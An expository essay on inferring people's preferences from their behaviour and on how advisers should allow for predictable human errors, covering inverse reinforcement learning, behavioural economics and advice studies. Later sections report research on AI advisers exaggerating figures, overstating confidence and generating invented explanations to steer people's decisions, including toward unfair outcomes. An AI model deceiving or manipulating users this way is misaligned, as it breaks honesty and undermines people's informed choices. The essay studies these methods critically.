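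Observing what people do after a break from a platform avoids some of these problems. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Once they were free to return, they used Facebook 22% less and reported greater well-being. This suggests that some of their earlier use was habit, though they resumed most of it.

Platforms can use both clicks and surveys. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in rankings can help retain users. A platform could use its limited survey data to find the kinds of content for which clicks and survey answers conflict, such as angry political posts, and rely more on clicks for the rest.

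## Telling a mistake from a preference

When clicks and survey answers disagree, a platform has to decide which to treat as the mistake. Anyone who gives advice has the same problem, because an adviser needs to know which of people's actions are mistakes, while a forecaster only needs to know what people will do.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each face the earlier choice between a sure $5 and a 50% chance of $12, and all take the $5. Ann is cautious and values an amount of money at its square root. Ben wants as much money as possible on average, but he treats a probability p of winning as p², so he sees the 50% chance as 25% and values the gamble at $3. Cara always takes whatever is certain, out of habit. An adviser should leave Ann alone, tell Ben that his chances are better than he thinks, and ask Cara what she wants.

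Observing more choices helps distinguish Cara from Ann and Ben. If the prize rises to $25, Ann and Ben gamble and Cara still takes the $5. But Ann and Ben always make the same choice between a sure amount and a gamble with one prize, so even thousands of such choices would not show which of them needs correcting. Ann prefers a chance p of winning x dollars to a sure s dollars when p√x > √s. Squaring both sides gives p²x > s, which is Ben's rule.

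A gamble that pays something either way would distinguish the mistake from the preference. Suppose the choice is between a sure $7 and an even chance of $12 or $4. Ann gambles. Ben thinks the $12 has only a 25% chance, so he values the gamble at $6 and takes the $7. The test works because there are only two possible explanations, but someone who was a little cautious and also misread the odds a little could make either choice.

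### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) is named for tasks in which the goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's knowledge, but the data record only behaviour. The designer has to work backwards from the behaviour to the mental state.

Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry never runs out of milk, and it finds new foods that the owner likes. But the owner cannot resist Doritos and used to keep only a few small bags at home as a compromise. The pantry starts ordering large bags, the owner finishes them, and the pantry orders more. The pantry correctly predicts what the owner will eat, yet the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to and would hardly mind losing the pantry.

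More records of what people eat would improve the forecast but wouldn't show whether they eat it by mistake or by preference. Kleinberg et al. compare the problem to sonar. A submarine's crew can measure how long a sound takes to return, but they need to know the speed of sound in water to turn that time into a distance. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so one that returns after two seconds has reached an object about 1,500 metres away and come back. Interpreting behavioural data similarly requires a theory of how mental states produce behaviour, but people easily overlook this because the reason for a click or a purchase seems obvious.

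Programs that copy experts have the same problem. Developers usually train an X-ray reader to predict what radiologists say, although they want the radiologists' best judgment. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, but as far as Kleinberg et al. know, no such program allows for fatigue. Developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working. Similarly, baseball's rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call strikes in a shorter, wider oval, so a robot trained on their calls would learn the oval.

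Kleinberg et al. suggest comparing several kinds of behaviour. People click more automatically than they comment or read to the end, so if many people click on an article but few finish it, the clicks may not reflect what they prefer. But even the most careful recorded behaviour may contain some error, and estimating what people would do if they were more careful requires a mathematical model of carelessness. A partial correction can still be worthwhile. Search engines, for example, give better results when they correct for people's habit of clicking on whatever is near the top.

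### Why any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who lacks such a model but already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. This observer can forecast the person's behaviour perfectly and has nothing left to learn by watching.

They describe the person as a pair. One part is a reward function, which scores every action in every situation by how well it serves the person's goals. The other is a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. A pair fits if its planner, given its reward function, produces exactly what the person does. Many pairs fit someone who takes the $5:

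| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest score | Taking the $5 scores 1, gambling scores 0 |
| Picks the action with the lowest score | Taking the $5 scores −1, gambling scores 0 |
| Takes the $5 whatever the scores are | Everything scores 0 |
| Misreads the odds, then picks the highest score | More money scores higher |

The first three rows describe an agent that pursues its goals perfectly, one that perfectly pursues the opposite of its goals, and one with no goals. Armstrong and Mindermann show that all three can explain any behaviour. In fact, every reward function fits any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the rewards and produce the behaviour anyway. They also cite an earlier theorem that, whatever an assistant does, some goal consistent with the observed behaviour makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

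When theories fit the data equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour takes 1,000 lines. Running its planner on its reward function produces that behaviour, so a program for the behaviour alone needs at most a few more lines. Describing the perfect pursuer takes a few lines beyond that, to give a score of 1 to whatever the person does. The perverse and goalless pairs are just as easy to describe. All three therefore take little more than 1,000 lines, and a preference for simplicity cannot rule them out.

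The true pair also has an opposite, in which every score is reversed and the planner reverses the scores again before using them. Both pairs produce the same behaviour. The reversals add almost nothing to the program, so the opposite pair is about as simple as the true one. An assistant that picked the opposite pair would work against everything the person wanted.

These results assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a score take little code. Somebody could design a language that describes the true pair with a single character, but they would need to know the true pair first.

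Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that any pair people would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. In one experiment, participants disagreed about which answers to a famous problem about gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Calling a choice a mistake therefore seems to add information that the behaviour does not contain. This argument is less certain, but the opposite pair is a serious problem even without it.

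In one of their examples, a poker player holds a full house, which loses only if her opponent has the two remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want money and think he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand. Knowing how she reached her decision would reveal which goal she had, but only to an observer who could tell her thoughts about the cards from her thoughts about him.

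People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. An AI system would need some assumptions like these too.

### Writing the bias down

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers goals from behaviour, assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a program that only imitates people can succeed even if it gets their goals wrong. The assumption matters a great deal for a program that tries to serve those goals.

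*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models false belief and temptation explicitly. In its model of temptation, the value of a reward d days away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. If k is 1, $100 today is worth $100 to the person and $110 tomorrow is worth only $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so someone who plans a month ahead to wait for the $110 will take the $100 when the day comes.

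Researchers compared two models of how an imaginary person chose where to eat. On two trips out of three, the person ended up at a doughnut shop. On the other, they took a longer route to a vegetarian café to avoid passing the doughnuts. A model that treated errors only as noise inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. A model that included temptation gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, because the detour made sense for someone who did not trust their own willpower.

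Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the café. This is weak support, since the split is nearly even and people can be wrong about one another. The inference also depends on which biases the model includes. For example, the model can't represent someone who loves doughnuts but sometimes goes to the café out of guilt.

### Learning the bias from data

If nobody can list all of people's biases, a program might learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger of assuming the wrong bias. A student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program that assumed the student was impatient might infer that they enjoy writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing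 it again.

Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues still needed some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the program is given the person's goals in some of those tasks or that the person is close to rational. They tested this on simulated agents that had various biases and moved around a grid collecting rewards. The table shows what share of the maximum reward a program earned for the agent by pursuing the goals it had inferred.

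| Assumption about the agent | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Rational apart from noise | 79.7% |
| Bias learned, goals known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Bias learned, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% |
| Bias learned with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. Given 8,000 examples of behaviour but no assumption about goals or competence, the program earned almost nothing.

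But learning the bias required a neural network that only approximated planning, which reduced the reward from 98.1% to about 87% when the agent was perfectly rational. Exact planning that wrongly assumed rationality also beat the network when agents were biased but made no random errors. When an otherwise rational agent did make random errors, exact planning earned only 9%. Better networks might reduce the loss from approximation. Knowing some of the person's goals in advance is harder outside a simulation.

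### What a known bias gives away

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than perfectly rational behaviour does, provided the observer knows the bias.

Noise is the simplest case. We can infer how strongly someone prefers the better of two options from how often they mistakenly pick the worse one. Under the noise rule used earlier for gambles, with η set to 1, a person picks the better option 55% of the time when the difference in value is 0.2 and 88% of the time when it is 2. If they never made mistakes, they would pick the better option every time in both cases, and we couldn't tell from those choices how much they preferred it.

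Short-sightedness can also help an observer infer preferences. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic with one of four possible sets of priorities. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the priorities, and an observer gave the true set a typical probability of 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who planned three steps ahead and cared a lot about speed would swerve off the road to overtake, which raised that probability to 50%.

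When Chan and colleagues modelled biased agents as rational apart from noise, their inferences about what the agents wanted were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess. Suppose a short-sighted person settles for a small reward nearby because they never notice a large one further away. An observer who assumes they saw both will conclude that they don't much want the large one. Modelling the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, was often enough to beat the noise assumption.

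These were all simulations because researchers across the field have trouble checking inferences about real people's goals. To check one, they need to know the person's goals already, and they would usually have to infer those from what the person does or says.

### Small errors in the model

Real people never match a model exactly, so it matters whether a small error about their biases causes a small or a large error about their goals. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that either can happen. When actions vary continuously, as in steering, a tiny mistake in the model can make the squared distance between the inferred goal and the true one more than half its maximum. But the proof constructs a person whose bias appears at exactly the actions the observer saw, which is unlikely in practice.

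A further condition is, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes a person who already prefers it switch away. When this holds, the average squared error in the inferred goal is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the model, so halving the model's error halves this limit. The condition usually held for the simulated biases, but it fails in a simple navigation problem.

Researchers avoided the problem of unknown goals by giving ten people a known one, landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. A program then had to infer the pad's position from their flying. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed near-perfect flying misplaced the pad. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers made its model of the pilots more realistic. This is encouraging, but the researchers' theory assumes that only one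 goal fits the behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann deny.

Economists often assume that people are rational because doing so lets them answer questions about policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model that inferred Danish car buyers' preferences from what they bought under a very high tax on new cars. It predicted that a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most people better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. The revenue forecast requires only an accurate prediction of what people will buy, but the claim that they will be better off also requires that their purchases reflect what is good for them. If buyers underestimate what they will spend on fuel, the model could interpret that error as a preference for cars that use more of it.

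### Testing for bias by intervening

A system can also change someone's situation and see how they respond. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) first shows why watching may not be enough. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and a player remembers every win but mistakes half of the losses for wins. The machines then seem to this player to pay out 90% and 60% of the time. An unbiased player whose machines actually paid out at those rates would make the same choices. An observer who sees only the choices and does not know the true odds can therefore do no better than guess which player is biased, however long the game lasts.

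Confirmation bias works differently, because the distortion grows with the player's confidence. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect it by making a machine the player trusts fail many times in a row. An unbiased player eventually stops using the machine, while a player with a strong enough bias explains the losses away and keeps using it. The test may not work for a bias that doesn't depend on the player's beliefs. It is still unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

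The test also requires deliberately making someone's choices fail, which is hard to justify outside an experiment. And it compares only two explanations. A diner who keeps returning to a restaurant after several bad meals may be ignoring the evidence, or may like the owner.

### Is there a rational self to find?

All these methods assume that some consistent goal lies behind a person's behaviour. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

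In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed a standard of welfare that does not require telling mistakes from preferences. Roughly, option A is better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available, however the options are presented. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes whichever of fruit and cake is at the front, but never takes a stale sandwich. By this standard, fruit and cake are both better for the customer than the sandwich, and neither is better than the other.

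An adviser who follows this standard will seldom overrule anyone, but will often have no advice to give. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood or overlooked something, such as a wrong label on the cake. Discarding such choices can settle more comparisons, but somebody has to decide what counts as a misunderstanding, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that nobody can decide this from the choices alone.

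Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, criticize the wider practice of correcting people's choices for error to find out what they really prefer. In their view, it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They ask what the cafeteria customer would choose with complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. The customer might still want whichever they saw first, the fruit or the cake, because a person can reason correctly and still have desires that depend on the display. There may then be no true preference between fruit and cake to recover.

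Daniel Hausman replied the same year in *On the Econ Within* (an "Econ" is the perfectly rational person of economic theory). He argued that economists can correct for mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. They can treat the corrected preferences as evidence of what would benefit the person, just as a doctor can give advice without assuming that a hidden self in the patient already agrees with it. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but an adviser then needs another account of what benefits people.

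Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, defended a narrower definition of a mistake. A choice is mistaken if the person misunderstood the options and would choose differently if they understood them. Ben is mistaken by this test, because he has the odds wrong and would gamble if he had them right. Ann is not mistaken, and apparently neither is the owner of the smart pantry, who knows what is in the bag.

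Kleinberg et al. would side with the owner who bought small bags, because they define "preferences" as what people would choose with more deliberation. They concede that nobody can measure true preferences and that the phrase may be meaningless. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues for judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, not by how well they satisfy corrected preferences. A pantry built on that principle might offer both sizes and let its owner set a limit.

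The dispute makes little difference to someone like Ben, since nearly everyone would agree to tell him the correct odds. It matters for people who understand their options and still choose inconsistently. A system that favours one of their choices over another needs a reason, and predicting more accurately what they will do next cannot provide one.

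## Advice to people whose errors can be predicted

An adviser who knows which choice is best must still decide how much to allow for the mistakes people will probably make. This is easier in a negotiation, where the adviser helps one side and only needs to predict the other.

### Raiffa's rule for negotiators

Howard Raiffa took this approach in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982). Game theorists had studied bargaining between perfectly rational people, but Raiffa wanted to help a real negotiator deal with what he called "erring folks like you and me". He advised one side on what to do and used descriptive research to predict what the other side would do, as Tsay and Bazerman (2009) explain in *A Decision-Making Perspective to Negotiation*.

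Suppose a client can offer another person a share of $100. If the other person refuses, both get nothing. A rational person who cared only about money would accept $1, but an adviser with records of similar offers might forecast a refusal.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Client's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5% | $4.95 |
| $20 | 35% | $28.00 |
| $30 | 65% | $45.50 |
| $40 | 90% | $54.00 |
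| $50 | 98% | $49.00 |

With these invented figures, a client who wants the most money on average should offer $40. The adviser doesn't need to know whether people who refuse $20 are making a mistake or standing up for fairness, because the forecast is the same either way.

The client's goals matter. In one experiment that Tsay and Bazerman cite, people preferred an outcome that gave each side $7 to one that gave them $8 and the other side $10. An adviser who insisted that such a client take the $8 would be replacing the client's goals rather than correcting an error.

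Clients make predictable mistakes too. In one negotiation class, 68% of MBA students expected their results to be in the top 25%, so at least 43% of the class were wrong. Explaining the facts may not help. Tsay and Bazerman describe an experiment in which extra neutral information made people's ideas of a fair settlement more self-serving.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have a standard example of someone whose future mistakes affect what they should do now. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't write the comments, the student will get no job. She is able to write the comments, but if she agrees, she won't write them.

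The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original case to Holly Smith in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a version in 1986. Actualists think what she ought to do depends on what she would do afterwards, so she should decline. Possibilists think it depends on what she could do, and agreeing is part of the best course open to her, so she should agree. Both sides accept the forecast that she won't write the comments, but they disagree about whether it is relevant.

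Suppose the first-rate job is worth 10, the second-rate job 6 and no job 0. If p is the chance that she writes the comments, agreeing is worth 10p on average. An actualist who reasons from probabilities would tell her to agree only if p is above 60%, while a possibilist would tell her to agree even if p were 1%.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome, even when only the person's own interests are at stake. For example, the best plan for someone afraid of flying might be to buy a plane ticket and board, but if they buy the ticket and then stay at home, they lose the money. Possibilists reply that people can have a second, conditional duty. On this view, the professor ought to agree and write the comments, but given that she won't write them, she ought to decline.

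Actualism seems to let someone escape a duty by being the sort of person who wouldn't carry it out. It can also recommend terrible acts. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody. Actualists have to say that, of the choices open to him today, he should kill one person.

Jackson and Pargetter's version implies that the professor ought to decline and also that she ought to agree and write the comments, though she can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their defence that she can still do everything she ought. If she agreed and wrote the comments, it would no longer be true that agreeing leads to nothing, and her reason to decline would disappear. Critics complain that this doesn't tell her which obligation to act on now.

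A friend who knew the professor's habits would surely advise her to decline, which seems to support actualism. Possibilists answer that good advice need not match what a person ought to do. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left. *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), a blog post by an actualist, replies that actualists can make their case without appealing to advice. A well-meaning spectator who knew the professor would be exasperated to see her agree, which suggests that agreeing is a bad decision.

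Without settling this dispute or saying anything false, an adviser can tell the professor that the best thing would be to agree and write the comments, that she has rarely done so in the past, and that she should decline unless something changes. A lie is needed in Feldman's case only because the child reacts perversely to the truth.

The adviser can also look for something that would change the forecast. Some philosophers take the middle position that the professor's future failure excuses her from agreeing only if nothing she decides now would prevent it. Suppose that without help there is a 20% chance that she writes the comments. Promising a colleague a draft by Friday would raise the chance to 80%, but the added stress would count as a loss of 1. Agreeing without the promise is worth 2, declining is worth 6, and agreeing with the promise is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7. To find this option,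 the adviser needs to forecast what she would do under each arrangement.

### Actual and considered choices

The professor knows what would be best, but many people who need advice do not. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, describe their situation with a simple formula:

error = actual choice − considered choice

The considered choice is what a person would choose after careful thought with all the information available at the time. (Ludwig and colleagues call this "reflective equilibrium", a term they adapt from the philosopher John Rawls.) It does not require hindsight, so buying fire insurance for a house that never burns down can be a considered choice. An adviser tries to reduce the error.

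Common ways of dealing with people's choices rely on different assumptions about their errors. Leaving people alone makes sense if their errors are close to zero. A nudge, such as enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, changes how options are presented but keeps them all available. Nudging makes sense if most people err in the same direction, for example by saving too little. A traditional recommender system suggests what similar people have chosen, which makes sense if their errors average out to zero.

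Suppose three workers save the following shares of their pay.

| Worker | Actual choice | Considered choice | Error now | Error if enrolled at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 3% | 10% | −7 | −2 |
| Eli | 6% | 6% | 0 | +2 |
| Fay, who is behind on her rent | 5% | 1% | +4 | +7 |

If the employer enrols everyone at 8% and nobody opts out, average saving rises from 4.7% to 8%, but the errors still add up to 11 points because Dana's error shrinks by as much as Eli's and Fay's grow in total. A recommender trained on the choices of workers like Dana would do no better, since it would suggest that she keep saving 3%.

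Supporters of nudges expect people like Eli and Fay to opt out. If both did, enrolment would help Dana and harm nobody. Ludwig and colleagues answer that people often accept a default without thinking about it or noticing it. Someone who doesn't realize that their pay has fallen may even borrow the difference on a credit card. Automatic enrolment therefore works best when most people err in the same direction and the exceptions pay attention.

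### Save More Tomorrow

Asking people what they want is another way to find the exceptions. *Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2004) describes a company that offered its workers a meeting with an investment consultant. Of 315 eligible workers, 286 accepted, so most were willing to hear advice about a choice they could have made alone.

The consultant's software calculated how much each worker should save, and usually recommended the maximum the plan allowed. In the consultant's experience, the average worker who heard that figure did nothing. Most were living from one pay cheque to the next. The consultant therefore first asked how much more each worker was willing to save. If a worker was unwilling to raise their saving rate by more than 5 percentage points at once, the consultant limited the recommended increase to 5 points.

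A smaller recommendation might work better if more people would follow it. Suppose workers save 4% of their income and the software recommends 15%. If one in ten follows that advice, the average saving rate rises by 1.1 percentage points. If the software recommends 9% instead and seven in ten follow it, the average rises by 3.5 points.

Ludwig and colleagues report that 28% of the workers who met the consultant raised their saving immediately. Another 56% chose to start at their next pay raise, committing part of their future raises to the pension plan so they could save more without cutting their current take-home pay. The remaining 16% chose neither option. Like the professor's promise to her colleague, the plan had people make a decision now that would change what they did later. Among workers who joined, the average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% over 40 months.

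Workers chose whether to join, so those who did may have been more inclined to save than the rest. The consultant's explanation for the limit is also based on experience, not on an experiment that compared large and small recommendations. A higher saving rate does not prove that people were better off, as Fay's case shows. The strongest evidence that the plan served workers' own goals is that they picked it after discussing the alternatives.

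### Measuring a considered choice

Judging whether advice has helped requires an estimate of what the person would have chosen on reflection. Behaviour alone cannot settle this, for the reasons given in the previous section, but an experiment can sometimes provide good evidence.

In New York City, 47% of people who received a summons for a low-level offence failed to appear in court. Researchers redesigned the form so that the time and place were easy to find, and the rate fell by 7 percentage points, or about 15%. For the people who appeared because of the new form, missing court would almost certainly not have been a considered choice. The test is convincing because nobody disputes that a person deciding whether to go to court should know the date. It doesn't show how many of the people who still missed court understood the new form and stayed away on purpose.

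Ludwig and colleagues suggest a more general test based on stability. A system could give a small random sample of its users extra information, or describe the options differently. If their choices don't change, those choices are more likely to be well considered.

In a well-known experiment on sunk costs, students imagined running an airline that had spent most of a $10 million research budget on a new plane, only to learn that a competitor had built a better and cheaper one. Asked whether to spend the last $1 million on finishing their own plane, 85% said yes. When other students heard nothing about the money already spent, most said no. At least 35% of people would therefore answer differently depending on the description, so many of these answers were not stable.

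When a person's answers change, the change doesn't show which answer is the considered one. Theory can help decide in the company's case, because the money is gone whatever the company does next, but it could not help the people who gave contradictory answers about cancer treatments.

Stable choices can also be mistaken. Cara takes any sure payment out of habit, so she would pass the test easily. Someone who considers two options equally good might fail it without making a mistake.

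Asking people what they think of the advice is a poor substitute for the stability test. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the groups. By the stability test, this might mean that people had already made considered choices, but it might also mean that the chatbots mostly told people what they wanted to hear.

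Regret is weak evidence too. In one survey, more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more, but they were judging their earlier choices with information they didn't have at the time.

### Saying 20 to get to 60

The savings consultant sometimes recommended less than the software did because a larger figure would have put people off. An adviser might also exaggerate to allow for how people react to advice. Suppose a person estimates a quantity at 100, the truth is 60, and the person always moves halfway towards the advice they get. Advice of 60 would only bring them to 80, while advice of 20 would bring them to the correct figure of 60.

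In general, if a person gives advice a weight of w,

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

The advice that brings them exactly to the truth is

truth + ((1 − w)/w) × (truth − own estimate)

When w is one half, this is 60 + (60 − 100), or 20. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) derives this result as part of a more general rule for advisers who can predict how people will combine sources.

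The policy depends on predicting the weight correctly.

| Weight given to the advice | Final estimate if the adviser says 60 | Final estimate if the adviser says 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90 | 80 |
| 50% | 80 | 60 |
| 75% | 70 | 40 |
| 100% | 60 | 20 |

Saying 20 leaves the person closer to the truth only if they give the advice less than two-thirds of the weight. The policy does the most damage to people who trust the adviser completely.

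Moving halfway toward advice may not be an error. If two people's estimates are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, averaging them is sensible. Suppose the person's estimate is 100, the adviser's is 60, and the truth is 80. If the adviser honestly says 60, the person moves to 80, but if the adviser says 20, the person moves to 60. By exaggerating, the adviser removes the person's protection against the adviser's own mistakes.

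People may also notice that the adviser exaggerates. If they respond by cutting the weight they give the adviser's figures to one quarter, the adviser has to say −60 to bring them to 60, which is absurd for a price or a number of patients. A person who works out the adviser's formula can convert 20 back into 60, and then exaggerating achieves no more than honesty would.

The same formula works for any target. An adviser who would profit if the person settled on 50 would say 0. To the person, an exaggeration meant to help looks much like one meant to exploit them. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the adviser's target can be either the truth or an institution's own objective.

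Their main concern is that the person may also consult a personal AI assistant. Suppose there is an even chance of this, the assistant will say 80, and the person would then give equal weight to their own estimate and both pieces of advice. The adviser's best figure falls from 20 to about 13.8, and the person ends up at 56.9 without the assistant and 64.6 with it. No single figure is right in both cases, so an adviser who doesn't know whether the person will consult the assistant can't eliminate the error, even if they know everything else.

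Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simple version of the policy in an online forecasting game with 69 participants. They set the adviser's figure to offset the assistant's error, assuming that people would give both sources equal weight and ignore their own first guess. This reduced the average final error but did not eliminate it, partly because people still gave their first guess about a third of the weight.

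Exaggerated confidence can have a similar effect. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people to judge, for example, which period a painting came from or whether a comment was sarcastic. Participants answered, saw advice, and could then revise their answers. The advice was actually an average of other people's answers, used as a stand-in for an AI system. Participants changed their answers only about half the time.

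The researchers trained a model to predict these changes and used it to choose how much to overstate the advice's confidence. In a test with new participants, the overstated advice improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, who did two of the tasks, accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher than with the original advice.

These results show that honest confidence levels do not always lead to the most accurate decisions. But the advice was generally better than the participants' own judgment, and the gains were larger on tasks where the advice was more accurate. Participants also never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance to find out that the stated confidence was too high. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

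A more honest remedy is to change how much weight the person gives the adviser's estimate, instead of changing the estimate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people learned how reliable an AI adviser was over several exchanges only if they got feedback on the correct answers. An adviser with a good record could therefore show people that record. If that raised the weight from 50% to 90%, an honest estimate of 60 would move a person who started at 100 to 64 instead of 80. A person who later discovered the method would have no reason to trust the adviser less.

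Training can also reduce the error itself. Ludwig and colleagues describe a randomized trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers, some of whom took a course on errors of judgment. The course included a simulator that put them in ambiguous situations and gave feedback on their decisions. The training reduced their use of non-lethal force by 23%.

Saying 20 is most defensible when the person has asked for it, the way someone might set their own alarm clock ten minutes fast. Without permission, the policy works only if the adviser knows both the truth and how the person will react, and the person doesn't find out. An adviser who knows the truth can usually show the person some evidence instead.

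### From correcting errors to steering choices

A model that predicts how people respond to advice can also help someone mislead them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained neural networks to imitate people's choices. They then trained a second program, an adversary, against these networks until it could push them towards a chosen behaviour, and tested it on real people.

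In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary tried to steer them toward one of them, the target, by deciding before each choice which options would give a reward. It had to assign both options the same total number of rewards, but it could place the other option's rewards at moments when the person was unlikely to choose it. People picked the target about 70% of the time. In another task, the adversary arranged a series of symbols so that people made more mistakes about when to press a button.

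The third task was an investment game in which the adversary decided how much money to return to the person. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible and another to divide the money fairly. The adversary succeeded in all three tasks. The games were simple and repetitive, and a program that controls every reward has far more power than most advisers do.

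In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested something closer to ordinary advice. Participants judged, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend. They saw an AI system's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each fact counted for or against that recommendation.

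Li and Yin used 272 people's decisions to train models that predicted how others would respond. The models were right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. They then searched for explanations that would lead people to a chosen answer. Li and Yin started each search from random numbers and required only that the explanation support the system's recommendation, so the explanations did not describe how the system had reached its recommendation.

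Invented explanations meant to bias people against a group, such as women in the income task or Black defendants in the reoffending task, made decisions significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. The same models also produced explanations meant to improve accuracy, which did so significantly in three of the four. Participants found both kinds about as transparent and useful as the standard explanations. Being satisfied with an explanation therefore does not protect people from manipulation, and even a modestly accurate model of their behaviour can be enough to influence them.

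An AI adviser could also defend people against steering. Ludwig and colleagues point out that when a rule targets one confusing term in a credit card offer, the company can add another. They had a language model rewrite two offers so that the fees were easy to see. A tool like this could respond to new tricks faster than a regulator, though the researchers did not test whether it helped people choose better cards.

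Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. It applies even if nobody intended this effect. The article also bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

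An invented explanation that led a judge to jail the wrong defendant could well break this law. Telling someone 20 so that they settle on the correct answer of 60 probably would not, because it deceives them without causing significant harm. The law therefore leaves designers much freedom to decide how honest an adviser should be.

### Keeping the forecast and the advice apart

One option is to use separate models for prediction and advice. The predictor would learn from what people do, and the adviser from evidence about their considered choices. The predictor could then be a base model, which may predict people better than the post-trained version that advises them. Using separate models also prevents the adviser from recommending something merely because it is popular.

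Separating the model of human behaviour from the adviser does not prevent steering. In Li and Yin's experiments, the model was separate from the system that made the recommendations, and Li and Yin didn't need access to that system to manipulate people. What matters is how the adviser may use the forecast. It seems reasonable to let the forecast affect which plans the adviser suggests, as when the savings consultant looked for an increase that workers could manage. If the forecast also affects statements of fact, the adviser ends up saying 20.

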